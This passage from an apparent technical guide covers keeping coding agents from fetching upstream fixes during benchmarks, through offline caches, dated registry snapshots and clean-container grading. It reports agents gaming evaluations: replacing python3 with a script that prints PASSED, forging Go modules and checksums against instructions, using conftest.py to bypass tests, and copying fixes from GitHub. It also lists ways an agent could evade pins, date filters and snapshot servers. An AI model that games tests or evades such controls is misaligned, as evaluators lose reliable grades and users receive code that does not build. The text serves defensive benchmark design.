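A builder can make a pin harder to ignore by putting `tablelib==2.3.0` in a constraints file and pointing the environment variable `PIP_CONSTRAINT` to it. pip then applies the constraint to every installation, which prevents another package's installation from accidentally replacing the editable copy of tablelib. The constraint won't stop an agent that tries to get the newer release, because the agent can unset the variable or download the archive with `curl`. Requiring hashes for every installation won't stop it either, because pip shows the hash of the file it fetched and the agent can copy that hash into its own requirements file.

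Pins are still useful because they make an environment reproducible. Badertdinov and colleagues record exact versions with `pip freeze` and `conda env export` after each successful setup, because Python projects often leave their dependencies unpinned and a later rebuild could produce a different environment. But a frozen list also preserves any mistakes made during setup. If the setup installed tablelib 2.3.1 by mistake, the list pins that release and every rebuild will contain the fix.

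### Building the cache

For tablelib, the procedure would be:

1. **Resolve the dependencies of the base commit.** Use the project's lockfile if it has one. Otherwise, let the package manager choose from the versions available on 3 March 2025, which a date filter can enforce, and pin the result. Pin tablelib itself to 2.3.0.
2. **Start with empty cache folders in the task's own image.** The package manager will then choose files for the right operating system, processor and language version.
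3. **Run the whole task with the network open.** Build the project and run its existing tests, then apply the reference patch and the hidden tests and run everything again. Record every download with a logging proxy, because a test may fetch a data file without using a package manager.
4. **Copy the recorded files into a new image.** Leave behind the reference patch, the hidden tests and any build folders. Save a list of the files with their hashes, so that a later change is easy to notice.
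5. **Close the network and test the new image.** The reference patch should pass the hidden tests and an empty patch should fail them. Run the project's existing tests in the agent's container as well.
6. **Search the image for the fix.** The tests in step 5 can pass even if a later release is in the cache.

Using a package manager to download everything in advance is a useful start, but it can miss files that the tests need. Maven, a build tool for Java, has a command that, according to Apache Maven's *dependency:go-offline*, resolves all of a project's dependencies, including those of its plug-ins. But a bug report, Apache Maven's *go-offline / resolve-plugins does not resolve all plugin dependencies*, describes a very simple project with no dependencies of its own for which the command downloaded too few files, and the next offline build failed. The report concerns older versions of the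 plug-in, but running the build and tests would expose the same kind of gap in any version.

The final test must run offline to be informative. Dan and colleagues found that the offline cache in one SWE-Bench Pro image lacked a Go module, and they repaired the task by having the grader fetch it. This lets the grader assess the patch fairly, but the agent has no network access and still lacks the module, so it may be unable to build or test the code that uses it. Putting the module in the image would have made it available to both the agent and the grader.

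*SWE-rebench V2* aims for images that contain every required dependency, so that tests run without installing anything over the network. That is the right standard for an agent with a closed network.

### Settings for working offline

Each package manager has a setting that makes it use only local files. With the setting on, a missing package causes a quick error instead of a long wait. By default, npm waits up to five minutes for a request to finish and retries twice if the network fails, which could use up much of an agent's time limit.

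The commands below follow the pip, Go and Cargo manuals, npm's *Config*, and Astral's documentation for uv, its alternative to pip. The Maven settings come from Apache Maven's *Settings Reference* and *Offline Mode Design*.

| Package manager | Fill the cache | Work offline | Possible surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| pip | `pip download -r requirements.txt -d /wheels` | `pip install --no-index --find-links=/wheels -r requirements.txt` | Files suit the machine that downloaded them |
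| uv | Run the installation once with the network open | `--offline` or `UV_OFFLINE=1` | uv may keep using an old file after someone replaces it under the same name |
| npm | `npm ci --cache /npm-cache` | `npm ci --offline --cache /npm-cache` | `--prefer-offline` still requests missing files |
| Go | `go mod download` | `GOPROXY=off`, or `GOPROXY` set to the cache's `file://` address | `go mod tidy` adds the latest version of any missing module |
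| Cargo | `cargo fetch --locked` | `--offline`, or `--frozen` to enforce the lockfile too | Without a fixed lockfile, Cargo may choose different versions offline |
| Maven | `mvn dependency:go-offline`, then a full build and test run | `mvn -o`, or `offline` set to true in *settings.xml* | The first command may miss files for plug-ins |

The builder should put these settings in the container's environment or configuration files, so that a plain `pip install pytest` uses the cache even if the agent doesn't know where it is. For pip, that means setting `PIP_NO_INDEX=1` and `PIP_FIND_LINKS=/wheels`. An agent can change any of these settings, so blocking still depends on the network rule.

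Go also offers `go mod vendor`, which copies the packages needed for building and testing into a `vendor` folder in the repository. This works well for a fixed set of dependencies, but if the agent adds a package, it has to rebuild the folder and get the new package from another source. A separate module cache is more flexible and keeps a large folder of third-party code out of the checkout.

### When the cache contains the fix

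Suppose tablelib's tests use reportkit, an invented plug-in that prints test results as tables. The plug-in depends on tablelib and accepts any 2.3 release, the last of which was 2.3.1. The builder pins reportkit but doesn't pin tablelib because the container already has it. The builder then runs `pip download reportkit==1.8 -d /wheels`.

pip works out the dependencies as it would for an installation and downloads those too. It doesn't count the packages already in the container, so the editable copy of tablelib makes no difference. pip takes the newest release that reportkit accepts, and tablelib 2.3.1 goes into `/wheels`.

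An agent that lists the folder can unpack the new release's archive and read the four lines of the fix without making a network request. The tests don't reveal this because nothing has installed the release. `pip list` still shows the editable copy, the reference patch passes, and the empty patch fails.

Real projects have circular dependencies. For example, plug-ins for pytest depend on pytest, so a cache for a pytest task can end up with a later version of pytest if the builder includes a plug-in and forgets to pin pytest itself.

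To avoid this, the builder adds `tablelib==2.3.0` to a constraints file and passes it to the download command with `-c`. The cache then contains release 2.3.0, which is harmless because it predates the base commit and has the bug. If the chosen version of reportkit requires tablelib 2.3.1, pip reports a conflict, and the builder can pick an older reportkit.

A direct check is to ask pip for any later release while allowing it to look only in the cache:

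```
pip download --no-index --find-links=/wheels --no-deps --pre \
  -d /tmp/check "tablelib>2.3.0"
```

The command should fail. If it finds a file, the image isn't ready. The `--pre` option includes pre-release versions, which pip otherwise ignores. Listing the folder by name is a useful second check, because pip skips files built for a different Python version or processor.

This only covers one folder. uv and pip keep their own caches, and npm stores packages under hashes instead of readable names. Go does the same with repositories it clones directly, which it keeps in the `cache/vcs` folder of its module cache. A search by content is therefore a good backstop. The builder picks a distinctive line that the reference patch adds, unpacks the archives in the image and searches all the files for that line. Git compresses the files it stores, so the builder has to search cloned repositories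 with git itself. The search also finds copies inside other packages, such as the copy of requests that comes with pip.

The builder should test both checks on an image with tablelib 2.3.1 added, to make sure they find it. If they find the release in a real image, rebuilding the image from clean folders is safer than deleting the file, because uv's own cache may still contain a copy if uv has already read the release from `/wheels`. Astral's `uv cache clean` command can remove that copy.

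Sharing one environment between tasks can cause the same leak. Badertdinov and colleagues group a project's tasks by the first two parts of the version number. They prepare each group's environment at its most recent base commit, because later commits often repair the setup. *SWE-rebench V2* works out the installation steps on a project's latest task and reuses them for the older ones. Both approaches save much work on thousands of repositories.

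But suppose another tablelib task has a base commit from May 2025, when the project was still in its 2.3 series. That commit comes after the March fix, so if an environment prepared from it keeps an ordinary installed copy of tablelib or a leftover build folder, an agent working on the March task in it can read the fix. Builders can safely share the other dependencies as long as they install tablelib afresh from each task's base commit and repeat the search for every task.

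### Repairing what breaks offline

Build tools often cause offline installs to fail. When pip builds a package from source, it normally installs the build tools in a temporary environment, even if the container already has them. An offline `pip install -e .` can therefore fail even when the cache has every dependency in the requirements file. The builder can add the build tools to the cache, or install them in the container and use pip's `--no-build-isolation` option. If the builder compiles the dependencies in advance with `pip wheel`, the agent doesn't have to build them.

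Some npm packages use an install script to download a browser or another program. From version 12, npm blocks these scripts until the project approves them, and by default it also refuses dependencies from git repositories and most outside addresses. An older project may rely on install scripts and on both kinds of dependency. Its builder has to approve what the project needs while the network is open, or the recording run will leave files out of the cache. The builder also has to search any repository fetched this way for the fix.

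Packages with compiled code usually come in separate files for each operating system and processor. A builder who fills the cache on a Mac will get files that don't work in a Linux container. Filling it inside the task's image avoids the problem, but some teams run the same tasks on two kinds of processor and need files for both. pip can download for another machine with `--platform`, `--python-version`, `--implementation` and `--abi`. pip's manual recommends setting all four, because any left out default to the current machine. npm has similar settings called `cpu`, `os` and `libc`. Cargo fetches dependencies for every kind of machine by default, so it is less likely to miss something but may store unused files.

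The language version matters too. *SWE-rebench V2* keeps separate base images for major versions, such as Java 11, 17 and 21, because old and new projects need different ones. The harness can also cause a mismatch. In a comparison by Dan and colleagues, two harnesses gave the agent a different copy of Node (the program that runs JavaScript) from the one the grader used. In 13 trials, the agent rebuilt a compiled module with its copy, the grader crashed on that module, and the trial counted as a failure. A harness should keep its private copy of Node out of the agent's search path.

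Python and JavaScript packages may also need system libraries that their registries don't supply. Some of the Go projects in SWE-Bench Pro include C code, and Dan and colleagues had to add Linux kernel headers, which the C compiler reads, for five tasks. They discarded another task because one of its tests needed SoftHSM, a program that imitates a hardware device for storing cryptographic keys. Without SoftHSM the test was skipped, and the grader counted that as a failure regardless of the patch. Installing SoftHSM in the image would be the obvious fix, if the test then works. Builders should install system packages early and keep the image, because Linux distributions eventually retire their old package servers. Some of the harness-comparison images used Debian 11, whose retired package sources broke one harness's installer.

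Skipped tests can also reveal missing optional dependencies. For example, tablelib might need another library to read spreadsheets and skip its spreadsheet tests if that library is missing. The test run would look successful, but an agent couldn't reproduce a spreadsheet bug. npm leaves out development dependencies, which often include the test program, if the variable `NODE_ENV` is set to `production`. A quick way to find such gaps is to compare the number of skipped tests in the container with the number in the project's own automated test runs.

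A recording run can't capture every package that a correct solution might use. The reference patch may handle an unusual date format with a few lines of its own, while the agent would sensibly use an established date library. If the cache has no such library, the agent has to write more code or give up on that approach. It may even forge the package, which the grader then has to handle. The instructions can require the solution to use the packages provided, which is a normal rule in many real projects. If the builder allows new packages, the grader's environment must include them too, or correct patches that use them will fail.

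Adding a Go package offline takes one more setting. *go.sum* has no hash for the new module, so Go tries to look it up in the public database. With `GOSUMDB=off`, Go accepts the module from the cache without checking the hash, which is acceptable if the builder verified the files while the network was open.

### Choosing between a minimal and a generous cache

A minimal cache contains only what the recording run downloaded. It is small, and a person can review its file list in a few minutes. A larger cache adds packages that an agent might reasonably want, such as debugging tools, alternative test programs and popular libraries. The Cargo add-on cargo-prefetch downloads popular Rust packages for this purpose.

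The size of the cache can affect how much the agent learns about the answer. If the reference patch adds a new dependency, a minimal cache contains one package that the base commit doesn't use. An agent that compares the cache with the base commit's dependencies can then see which library the developers chose. The builder can't simply remove the package, because the hidden tests may need it. In a larger cache, it is one of many unused packages, so the agent learns much less from its presence.

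The more packages a cache contains, however, the more likely one of them depends on the target package. This is a particular risk for SWE-bench because some of its projects depend on one another. Sphinx needs requests, for example, and the plotting library seaborn needs Matplotlib. A single cache for all 12 projects would therefore contain copies of several target packages. A requests release that a Sphinx task needs could include the fix for a requests task, so a shared cache has to hide some files depending on the task.

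Copying an entire package registry is impractical. According to velodex, a program for mirroring registries, all of PyPI takes up many terabytes, though a mirror can leave out very large files and packages built for unwanted Python versions or processors. Separate 500-megabyte caches for the 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2 would take up 321 gigabytes. Container images can share identical layers, so a builder can save space by storing the common packages once and adding a small layer for each task.

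A mirror on the team's own network also saves space, but the team has to disconnect the mirror from the public registry. Otherwise, many mirrors would fetch any missing package on request, including tablelib 2.3.1. Badertdinov and colleagues use internal mirrors of PyPI and Linux packages to build their environments faster, and fetching on demand is useful for that.

For most bug-fix tasks, the best starting point is a minimal cache plus build tools, optional dependencies and a few common debugging tools. Trial runs can show what else to add, because a mirror in offline mode logs each request for a package it doesn't have, and pip's error messages appear in the trajectory. If several agents request the same date library, it is reasonable to add it, but a later release of tablelib should stay out of the cache even if they request it.

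## Serving a package registry as it stood on a past date

An offline cache contains only the packages its builder expected the task to need. A registry snapshot is more flexible because it serves everything a registry offered on a chosen date. An agent working on tablelib could install a pre-March 2025 version of a date library that the builder never considered, but a request for tablelib 2.3.1 would fail.

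### How a server hides later releases

A snapshot usually runs as a server between the container and the live registry. For Python, an installation goes like this:

1. pip asks the server which files exist for a package.
2. The server requests the list from PyPI, which gives the upload time of each file.
3. The server removes every file uploaded after the cutoff and sends pip the rest.
4. pip chooses a version as usual, then repeats the process for each dependency.

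pip needs only the server's address. If the agent lists tablelib's versions, 2.3.0 is the newest, and a request for 2.3.1 gives the same error as a request for a version that never existed.

The program pypi-timemachine works this way. Following its page on PyPI, a builder could start it with the time of tablelib's base commit (in UTC) and direct pip to it:

```
pypi-timemachine 2025-03-03T14:20:00
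pip install --index-url http://localhost:5000 python-dateutil
```

The page describes the program as alpha-quality, so a team should test it well before relying on it. For npm, *A Large Scale Analysis of Semantic Versioning in NPM* (2023) describes a proxy that removes versions published after a chosen date from the registry's responses.

Both servers let the user put the date in the address, so a researcher can use one server for many dates. But an agent can read the address in pip's settings and change 2025 to 2026. A server for coding agents should work out the date from the container that sent the request, and reject any address that contains a date.

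The snapshot server should also deliver the package files, and the network rule should block every other route to them. PyPI keeps these files on a separate file server, and anyone can work out a source archive's address from the package's name and version. If the container can reach that server, the agent can download tablelib 2.3.1 without consulting the filtered list.

In *Yesterday's Code, Today's Dependencies*, Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar (2026) built a date filter for Packagist, the PHP package registry. Their containers could not reach Packagist itself but downloaded package archives from hosting sites. This was adequate for their study, which measured how old projects behave with different dependencies. In a bug-fix task, the same arrangement could let the agent reach the code host.

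Package metadata can also leak information about later releases. An npm package's record includes the publish time of every version, as the documentation for AWS's package service shows. If the server removes 2.3.1 from the version list but leaves its publish time, the agent still learns that a later release exists. The record may also contain the newest release's README, which could describe the fix.

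### Date options in the installer

Package managers have their own date filters. The table follows the documentation from Astral and npm, and PyPA's *pip index*, a page from the group that maintains pip:

| Installer | Option | What it admits | How an agent can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| uv | `--exclude-newer` | Files uploaded before the date | Pass `--exclude-newer false`, or exempt tablelib alone |
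| npm | `--before` | Versions available on or before the date | Give a later date on the command line |
| pip | `--uploaded-prior-to` | Files uploaded before the date | Leave it out, or unset `PIP_UPLOADED_PRIOR_TO` |

These options run inside the agent's container. Like a pin, they prevent accidental upgrades of tablelib, but an agent trying to install the later release can get around them.

Date options are also useful to the builder, who has no reason to avoid them. *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (Vergopoulos, Müller and Vechev, 2025) describes SetUpAgent, which prepares old Python projects for testing. It makes uv ignore any dependency released after the issue was opened.

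A date option can also fail silently. JFrog's *How to Support Upload Date-Based Package Filtering for uv and pip* warns that older versions of Artifactory, the company's package server, leave out upload times, so the uv and pip options may produce an error or skip the date check without one. uv's documented behaviour is to treat a file without an upload time as unavailable unless the user has made an exception. This is safer, and a snapshot server should do the same.

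### Registries and archives that keep dates

Registries record different kinds of date:

| Registry | Date | Complication for a filter |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI | Upload time of each file | Files from one release can have different dates |
| npm | Publish time of each version | The server must also remove hidden versions from the list of times |
| Packagist | Release date of each version | Some development branches have no date |
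| Go module proxy | Commit time of each version | Developers may publish a release well after that time, and the proxy also serves unreleased commits |
| Maven Central | None in the list of versions | The server has to take dates from the files |

A filter can also damage the records it leaves in place. Packagist stores only the differences between some versions, so an older version's record may depend on a newer one. Mahmud and colleagues therefore had to expand the records before removing any. They also found that their mirror for Composer 1, an older version of PHP's package manager, lacked records of packages that can stand in for others. Correcting this changed one result from a loss of 7.1 points to a gain of 3.9. A team that writes its own filter should check some installations against known lockfiles before using it for hundreds of tasks.

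Some services save the past state of a package collection instead of reconstructing it from dates. Debian's is snapshot.debian.org, which has archived packages since 2005, according to *Toward Long-Term and Archivable Reproducibility* (2020). Each saved state includes index files that list the packages and their dependencies. *Uncovering and Mitigating the Impact of Frozen Package Versions for Fixed-Release Linux* (2024) used these files to trace how Debian's dependencies changed over time. A container can use the archive through one line in its package settings:

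```
deb [check-valid-until=no] https://snapshot.debian.org/archive/debian/20250303T000000Z bookworm main
```

The setting in brackets is needed because the installer would otherwise reject Debian index files that have expired. Since the date is part of the address, the container should reach the archive only through a proxy that accepts this one date.

The Guix package manager can return to a chosen revision of its whole package collection. *Reproducibility and Performance* (2022) gives an example that installs Python and NumPy as Guix defined them in October 2021. This recovers the build instructions and dependencies as well as the version numbers, but an agent could choose a later revision unless the builder also restricts that choice.

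### Choosing the cutoff for tablelib

The obvious cutoff is the time of the base commit. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) used it to build the environments for SWE-bench-Live, a benchmark of recent Python issues, replacing pip's usual index with a proxy that served only versions released by then.

Suppose, though, that tablelib's developers wrote their new test with rowcheck, an invented test helper. Its first release came out on 8 March, between the base commit and the merge. They also published a release candidate, tablelib 2.3.1rc1, on 12 March, two days before the final release. Each cutoff then admits different files:

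| Cutoff | rowcheck (8 March) | tablelib 2.3.1rc1 (12 March) | tablelib 2.3.1 (14 March) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base commit on 3 March | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| End of 9 March | Available | Hidden | Hidden |
| End of 13 March | Available | Available | Hidden |

If the registry cutoff is the date of the base commit, rowcheck is missing, so the hidden test can't run and even the reference patch fails. A cutoff of 13 March lets the test run but also gives the agent access to the fix, in pre-release 2.3.1rc1. PyPI's *Common questions* explains that pip installs a pre-release only on request, but the agent can request it by adding `--pre` or specifying that version.

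A cutoff of 9 March works here, but the builder has to know both release dates to find it. Other tasks may have no suitable date, because a project might publish a test build from the pull request before merging it, or might have already fixed the bug in another release series. If tablelib 3.0a1 had contained the fix since February, and pull request 412 only backported it to the 2.3 series, even the base-commit cutoff would let the agent download the fix.

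Two rules are therefore better. The first is a date rule that hides everything published after the base commit, with a named exception for the version of rowcheck that the tests need. The second allows only those tablelib releases up to 2.3.0 that the builder has checked. If only the hidden test uses rowcheck, the builder can install it for the grader alone and leave the agent's snapshot unchanged.

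A cutoff also needs a time and a time zone. pip and uv interpret a date without a time zone in the computer's local time zone, so two machines could treat files uploaded around midnight differently. Git records the time of each commit, which the builder can convert to UTC.

Even a sensible cutoff date won't reproduce the developers' environment exactly. Mahmud and colleagues tested this on PHP projects that had saved lockfiles. The package manager selected 80.7% of the locked versions on average when limited to those available by the project's release date, compared with 13.5% when it could also use current versions. Taking the oldest permitted versions recovered only 22.6%. Most remaining differences came from versions that were slightly too new, because the developers had written the lockfile before the release. A cutoff based on the newest package in the lockfile raised the average to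 88.9%.

A project's lockfile is thus a better guide to what its developers used than a date filter. When there is no lockfile, filtering by date still works better than installing current versions. In a separate set of 3,660 PHP releases without lockfiles, Mahmud and colleagues found that 54.9% passed their tests with date-filtered dependencies and 47.8% with current ones.

### Blocking the target package by name

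A rule for the name `tablelib` should cover every way of writing it. PyPI ignores capitalization, so a request for `TableLib` leads to the same package. The rule must apply both to the list of versions and to direct requests for a file.

The fix may also be available under another name:

- **Renamed forks.** Someone may have copied tablelib and published it as tablelib-plus. A fork can receive the fix before the original does, particularly if the person who reported the bug maintains it.
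- **Other distributors.** Each other collection, such as Conda's or Debian's, needs its own snapshot and a rule for the target package, or the network rule should block it.
- **Packages with a copy inside.** A reporting tool might include all of tablelib, as pip includes requests, and its own name and version number would give no hint of this.

Nobody can inspect every package on PyPI for copies of tablelib, but a package published before the base commit is unlikely to contain a fix that the developers wrote afterwards. With a cutoff that early, the builder can concentrate on known forks and packages admitted as exceptions, and search their files for a distinctive line from the reference patch.

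If the cutoff would have to move weeks later, many more packages could contain the fix, so it would be safer to keep the early cutoff and add exceptions as testing shows they are needed.

### What breaks and how to repair it

**Withdrawn releases** are a problem because a filter can show only what the live registry still holds. On PyPI, developers can delete a release, which removes its files, or yank it (mark it as unsuitable for normal use), which keeps the files but makes pip normally skip them. A builder can usually still install a yanked release by pinning its exact version, but a deleted one requires a saved copy or an older release that passes the same tests. In the PHP lockfile comparison, 61 of the projects needed a package or version that the mirror didn't have. Before restoring a withdrawn release, the builder should find out why the developers withdrew it, since it may have contained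 malicious code.

**Compiled files** sometimes appear long after the release they belong to. Suppose linesplit 1.4.2 came out in January 2025, but its developers added a compiled file for a new kind of processor in May. A March cutoff hides that file, so pip may try to compile linesplit from source, which fails if the container has no compiler. The builder can compile the January source once and serve the result, or allow the May file by its hash. Allowing every file that belongs to an old version is riskier, because someone could have built a later file from changed code.

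Recently built containers may already hold packages from after the cutoff, and the snapshot won't remove them. pip keeps an installed package if its version meets the requirements, and uv leaves newer packages in place unless the user asks it to reinstall them. The jq program that came with the container in Jain's example was a leak of this kind. The builder should install everything from the snapshot in a clean environment, then compare the release dates of all installed packages, including system packages, with the cutoff.

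Package managers can be too new for an old project. Of 157 PHP releases that passed with dated dependencies only under Composer 1, 148 used plug-ins that needed its older interface. Mahmud and colleagues let the system try Composer 1 when installation with Composer 2 failed, which is a good general fix. The older installer has to use the same snapshot, or it could fetch later releases.

Old package versions bring back **old security flaws**. Blocking outside connections and running the container without access to private data limit the harm. The builder can also allow a patched version of a dependency if the task still works with it. In *VulnBump*, where the task is to upgrade a vulnerable package, a cutoff at the base commit's date could hide the version the agent has to install. A fixed later date would work better, because every agent could then choose from the same upgrades.

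**Direct downloads** bypass the registry. A project may install a dependency from a git address, or a package may download a program during installation. uv's date option doesn't apply to git dependencies, and a server that filters PyPI never receives these requests. npm has `allow-git` and `allow-remote` settings to restrict them, but the agent can override both on the command line. The network rule should block these downloads, and the builder can supply the exact commit or file locally, as in an offline cache. Some projects also use registries that the snapshot doesn't cover. Mahmud and colleagues had to leave out 170 of 4,868 PHP releases for this reason.

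After these repairs, the reference patch should pass with the snapshot as its only source of packages. The builder should also try to fetch tablelib 2.3.1rc1 and 2.3.1 from the agent's container, both through pip and by direct file address. These attempts should fail, and so should putting a later date in the server's address.

### Few coding benchmarks document dated registries

SWE-bench-Live and SetUpAgent are two of the few documented examples of serving a registry as of a past date for bug-fix tasks. *TimeMachine-bench* (Fujii, Morishita and colleagues, 2026) used pypi-timemachine for a different kind of task, in which an agent updates a project to work with newer dependencies. It ran each project's tests once with packages from the date of the project's code and once with packages from July 2025. Of the projects that passed in the old environment, 36.8% failed at least one test in the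 new one. The Python version also differed in some cases, so package dates alone don't explain the difference.

All three projects added a date filter to recreate old environments, and they describe it as part of preparing the tasks. To use the filter to stop an agent from fetching upstream fixes, a builder has to keep the server running while the agent works and block the other routes to those fixes. Cursor's harness restricts the agent to package registries during the run, but Jain does not mention a date filter when describing it.

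Training systems offer even less evidence. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts the test dependencies in each task's image so that tests don't depend on the state of outside services. It controls the network through a separate component that the agent can't modify. That component would be a sensible place for a date filter, but the system is closer to an offline cache.

*RepoLaunch* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the program that built SWE-bench-Live to nine programming languages, and reports that the makers of GLM-5 used it to create tasks. The original date filter replaces pip's index, so each additional package manager would need its own filter. None of these projects reports how often agents obtained the fix with and without a dated registry, so the case for using dated registries to prevent fetching currently rests on how they work.

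### Choosing between a snapshot and an offline cache

| | Registry snapshot | Offline cache |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom for the agent | Almost any public package available by the cutoff | Packages the builder chose |
| Upkeep | A running server, with rules for each registry and task | Files to rebuild when a task changes |
| Reproducibility | Can change if the live registry deletes files | Stays the same while the files do |
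| Remaining leaks | Forks, bundled copies and errors in the filter | Later releases that the builder stored by mistake |

The main advantage of a snapshot is that an agent can change its approach without running into a missing package. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes two runs in which agents could not install a package they needed and had instructions not to create a substitute. Both agents noted the rule but built a fake package anyway, and one described this as part of the "expected environment setup". A snapshot of a public registry wouldn't have helped that agent, because the missing package belonged to an internal index, but it would prevent the problem for public packages.

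A cache is easier to reproduce and inspect than a registry snapshot because it holds a fixed and much smaller set of files. A snapshot that depends on the live registry may lose a release between two evaluations. Saving the registry's records and files prevents this but takes much more work. Mahmud and colleagues found 202,136 old PHP releases in the records they saved, and downloaded and indexed archives for 186,306 of them.

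A read-through cache, such as the one *VulnBump* uses for Maven Central, fetches missing files from the live registry, so new releases can enter it at any time unless the server filters them by date.

An offline cache is better for a fixed set of bug-fix tasks, especially in reinforcement learning, where thousands of simultaneous runs would depend on the snapshot server. A snapshot is worth the extra work when agents have to choose their own libraries, when tasks involve upgrades, or when a large collection of tasks changes too often to prepare each cache by hand.

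A team can also combine the two by filling its caches from a snapshot and disconnecting the snapshot before the run. Any package the builder adds later can then come from the same date.

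## Grading the patch apart from the agent's environment

Network rules and package caches limit what an agent can fetch, but the agent can still change its own container. If the tests run in that container, the result depends on everything the agent left there as well as on its patch. Clean-container grading avoids this by applying the patch to a fresh copy of the environment and running the tests there.

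### How leftovers change a grade

The original SWE-Bench Pro harness ran the tests in the container the agent had just used. It first restored the test files, but not the programs that run them. Dan and colleagues showed the weakness with a scripted agent that received full marks without editing any source code, by replacing `python3` with a script that prints PASSED.

In the same way, an agent could pass the tablelib task with an empty patch by installing release 2.3.1 or pointing Python at a new clone. It could also edit the installed files of linesplit, the helper library, so that tablelib no longer loses the last row.

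An agent may do this by accident, for example by editing an installed library while debugging and forgetting to undo it. Leftover files can also make a correct patch fail. Dan and colleagues found agents that had set their edits aside with `git stash` and then restored them. Python kept a compiled copy of the old code because the source file's size and timestamp had not changed, so the grader tested the old code.

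Cleaning the repository between runs isn't enough to make grading in a reused container reliable. In *Sandman*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a service at Amazon that runs containers for training agents. They graded real patches in reused containers, some of which contained planted leftovers. When they used only `git reset` and `git clean` between runs, 64 of 787 results were wrong, including all 60 that followed a planted change meant to corrupt the grade. Restoring the container to a recorded state produced no errors in this test, but this method can only restore what it records.

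A fresh container is simpler and usually starts quickly. In one set of Amazon's records, the median startup time was 4.1 seconds when the machine already had the image and 17.4 seconds when it had to download it.

### Clean-container grading step by step

1. **Stop the agent and its processes.** Otherwise, a background program could change files while the harness is saving them.
2. **Save the change as a patch.** Compare the repository with the base commit, and include new and binary files. A comparison with the latest commit would miss any work that the agent had committed.
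3. **Start a fresh container from the same task image.** Identify the image by its hash, because a name can later point to a different build. Use the same processor, memory and time limits as before.
4. **Apply the patch.** If it doesn't apply directly, V2 tries a three-way merge, in which git also uses the original version of each file.
5. **Restore the test files, add the hidden tests and run them.** The test program is the same one that would have run in the agent's container.
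6. **Report this result.**

Saving the patch is error-prone because git normally leaves out files that match the project's ignore rules, and an agent can edit those rules. The harness for *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of engineering judgement, therefore doesn't rely on the repository's git configuration when it captures changes.

Some task images also contain uncommitted edits from the builder's setup. The saved patch then includes these edits and may fail to apply to a fresh copy that already has them. In 165 of 640 gradings, the grader that Yan and colleagues used had to remove such edits before applying the patch. Grading a stored reference patch doesn't test for this problem, so a builder should also make the reference change inside a container and save it as the harness would save an agent's work.

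Step 5 can cause trouble if the agent has edited a file that the hidden tests also change. This prevented the hidden tests from being applied in 44 runs on the original SWE-Bench Pro. Before applying the hidden test patch, V2 restores every file that the patch changes.

A harness may need to transfer more than a patch. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, test agents on chains of 20 requests, each building on the last. They copy the repository's whole `.git` folder to the grading container, so their grader must also reject extra commits and several ways of making git substitute other content. For a single bug fix, a patch is easier to check. Harbor (2026), the framework V2 uses, also offers a separate grading container as a setting and copies over only the files the task lists.

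A fresh container inherits any fault in its image. Cuadron and Gupta had a language model repair task images that failed their checks. A later audit found that some repaired images manipulated the tests. Some of these made a passing test fail at the base commit, to create the failure a valid task needs, and others treated the reference patch specially when git applied it. The researchers dropped all 32 environments the audit flagged.

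### Two grades and a rule for disagreements

V2 runs the tests in both the agent's container and a clean one. If the results disagree, the harness grades the patch twice more in clean containers and uses the majority of the three clean grades.

The repeats make unreliable tests less likely to cause a correct patch to be rejected. Suppose a correct patch fails by chance in one run out of ten, in either container. A single clean grade would reject it 10% of the time, but V2's rule rejects it only 2.8% of the time. A patch that depends on something missing from the clean container is still rejected, because it fails all three clean grades.

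Running both grades also shows which trajectories to review. If a patch passes in the agent's container but fails every clean grade, something outside the patch probably made it pass, and the trajectory should show what it was.

### Forged dependencies in SWE-Bench Pro V2

Some agents in V2 could not download a dependency because the network was closed, so they faked one. Gemini did this in three tasks by inventing entries in Go's checksum files or editing the shared module cache. Opus 5 and Inkling, an open-weight model, each forged a version of a module and added a matching checksum entry. All of these solutions passed in the agent's container but failed in the clean one.

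Go projects illustrate the method. Go looks for a project's modules in its cache or on a proxy, and an agent can set the proxy address to a local folder. If the agent puts a small imitation of the missing module in that folder and adds the imitation's hash to *go.sum*, the project builds. The clean container doesn't have the folder, so Go has to find the real module. The build fails if that version doesn't exist or its contents don't match the recorded hash.

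Three of the benchmark's 642 tasks make up about half a percentage point, so the forgeries would hardly have changed Gemini's score. The rest of the agent's code may also be sensible even when a patch fails the clean grade, because the agent may have written it against an imitation of a library that it had no way to install. Failing the patch is still fair, because a user who applied it would have a project that doesn't build.

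### Which fetched fixes survive

Grading the patch in a clean environment excludes a fetched fix that stayed outside the repository, such as an installed copy of tablelib 2.3.1, because the patch doesn't contain it.

Grading the patch in a clean environment doesn't remove a fix that the agent copied into the checkout or read and rewrote, because the patch contains the repaired code. The 351 passing solutions that a frontier model copied from GitHub on the original SWE-Bench Pro would therefore also have passed in a clean environment.

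An agent can also put a forged dependency inside the patch, where clean grading keeps it. Dan and colleagues look for three signs of this:

- **Redirected dependencies.** A `replace` line in *go.mod*, the project's list of modules, tells Go to take a module from somewhere else. V2's audit looks for lines that lead to a folder in the patch or to an absolute path on the machine.
- **Checksums for absent packages.** If *go.sum* gains an entry for a module that the image doesn't contain, an agent without a network could not have computed the hash from the real files.
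- **Large new folders that imitate a library.** The agent may have written its own version of a third-party package and included it in the repository.

A match is a reason to read the patch rather than reject it automatically. Projects with several modules in one repository often have legitimate `replace` lines, and an agent may write a small helper library because the task calls for one.

For a Python task such as tablelib, a builder could look for requirements that point to a local folder or a web address. A new top-level folder called `linesplit` would also be suspicious, because Python might load it instead of the real library. The builder could also look for a changed version number or a large block of code from release 2.3.1, either of which suggests that the agent copied more than the four-line fix. These checks can't detect an agent that copied only those four lines.

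Test-configuration files need their own rule. pytest automatically runs code in files called `conftest.py`, and one of Amazon's agents used such a file to bypass the tests. The file is part of the repository, so pytest would run it in a clean container too. Yan and colleagues now leave test-configuration files out of the patch. This could break a task whose real solution changes one of them, but the builder can check the reference patch for such changes.

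### When the patch changes a dependency version

Some patches change which packages the project needs, and their grade depends on whether the grader reinstalls dependencies and where it gets them. Suppose a bug in linesplit causes the missing row, and version 1.4.3, released in February 2025, fixes the bug. One agent raises the linesplit version in tablelib's requirements. Another adds `tablelib==2.3.1` to the test requirements and changes nothing else.

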